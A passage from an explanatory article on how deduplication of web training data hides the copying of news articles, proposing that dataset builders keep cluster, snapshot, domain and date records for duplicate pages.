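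Audits by domain have the same limit. A count of state media websites would have missed most of the Chinese web pages that Waight and colleagues matched with state-coordinated articles.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found that ChatGPT's search function had cited a website that plagiarized a New York Times article instead of the Times itself. This was retrieval, in which a chatbot finds a page while answering, so it isn't evidence about what OpenAI's models trained on. But the cause is similar, because a system that can't reach or recognize the original may still find the copy. With retrieval, a reader can at least open the cited page and investigate, whereas text that a model learned in training normally comes with no link.

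### Records that would keep the copies visible

Dataset builders could remove surplus copies from the text and still keep a record of them. Olmo 3's developers accepted that thorough deduplication would discard the information in duplicate counts, but builders can save those counts separately. Several projects already keep part of what is needed:

| Record | What it would show | What it can't show alone |
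|---|---|---|
| Cluster identifier and size | Which pages matched, and how many | Whether they were reprints or repeat visits |
| Number of snapshots | How long the text stayed online | How many outlets printed it |
| Number of domains | How many sites carried the text | Whether one company owns the sites |
| Earliest publication date | Which page may be the original | Who wrote the story |

Labelling duplicates instead of deleting them is the simplest option, because a MinHash program has to group pages into clusters before it can delete any. Vinagre and colleagues changed FineWeb's software so that users can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster's identifier and size. A developer can then apply a different rule later, such as preferring copies from news agencies, without detecting the duplicates again.

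A cluster size counts only the copies that were compared with each other. In the earlier example with 32 shards, the 40 versions of a wire story leave about 23 surviving pages, each with its own cluster size. About 12 of those pages would have been alone in their shard, so they would be recorded as unique. A second pass across shards doesn't automatically correct the sizes. If one shard had ten copies and another had five, the second pass compares only the two survivors, so the program has to add the earlier sizes to get 15.

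Size also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of copying. An article that one site kept online through 12 snapshots and an article that 12 sites printed on the same day both produce 12 pages. Nijkamp and colleagues keep separate snapshot and domain counts for xGen-small, which would distinguish the two. A list of each domain's owner would also show whether the 12 sites belong to one chain.

xGen-small's developers store a basic record for each document, with its URL, crawl time, language and a hash of its text, but no publication date. Adding one would narrow the search for the original. But the earliest date in a cluster often belongs to a news agency's client rather than the agency itself, so it is better to treat the date as one piece of evidence than to automatically pick the earliest copy.

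Builders could preserve more information by collecting such evidence from all the copies before deleting any. Suppose each of five newspapers has a 30% chance of leaving the agency credit in place. Keeping one page at random gives a 30% chance of preserving the credit, while checking all five pages first and saving any credit line raises the chance to 83%, if the newspapers edit independently. In the Mineola example, combining the two versions would restore both the agency credit and the dateline.

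These records would take up little space compared with the text. Saving an eight-byte cluster identifier and an eight-byte domain code for each of the 38.7 billion pages that entered Olmo 3's deduplication would take about 0.6 terabytes, compared with 36.5 terabytes for the text that remained at the end. Full URLs would take up several times more space than the codes, but still much less than the deleted pages.

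Publishing the records may be harder than storing them. A list of every page that matched a newspaper's article would help the newspaper find unlicensed copies, and it could become evidence against a company that trained a model on those copies. Developers of commercial models therefore have a reason not to release such a list, even if they keep one. Lists like this are more likely to be published with open datasets.

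The records would also cover only the copies that a detector finds. An article reworded by a chatbot would still appear as a separate story with one page, one domain and a later date.
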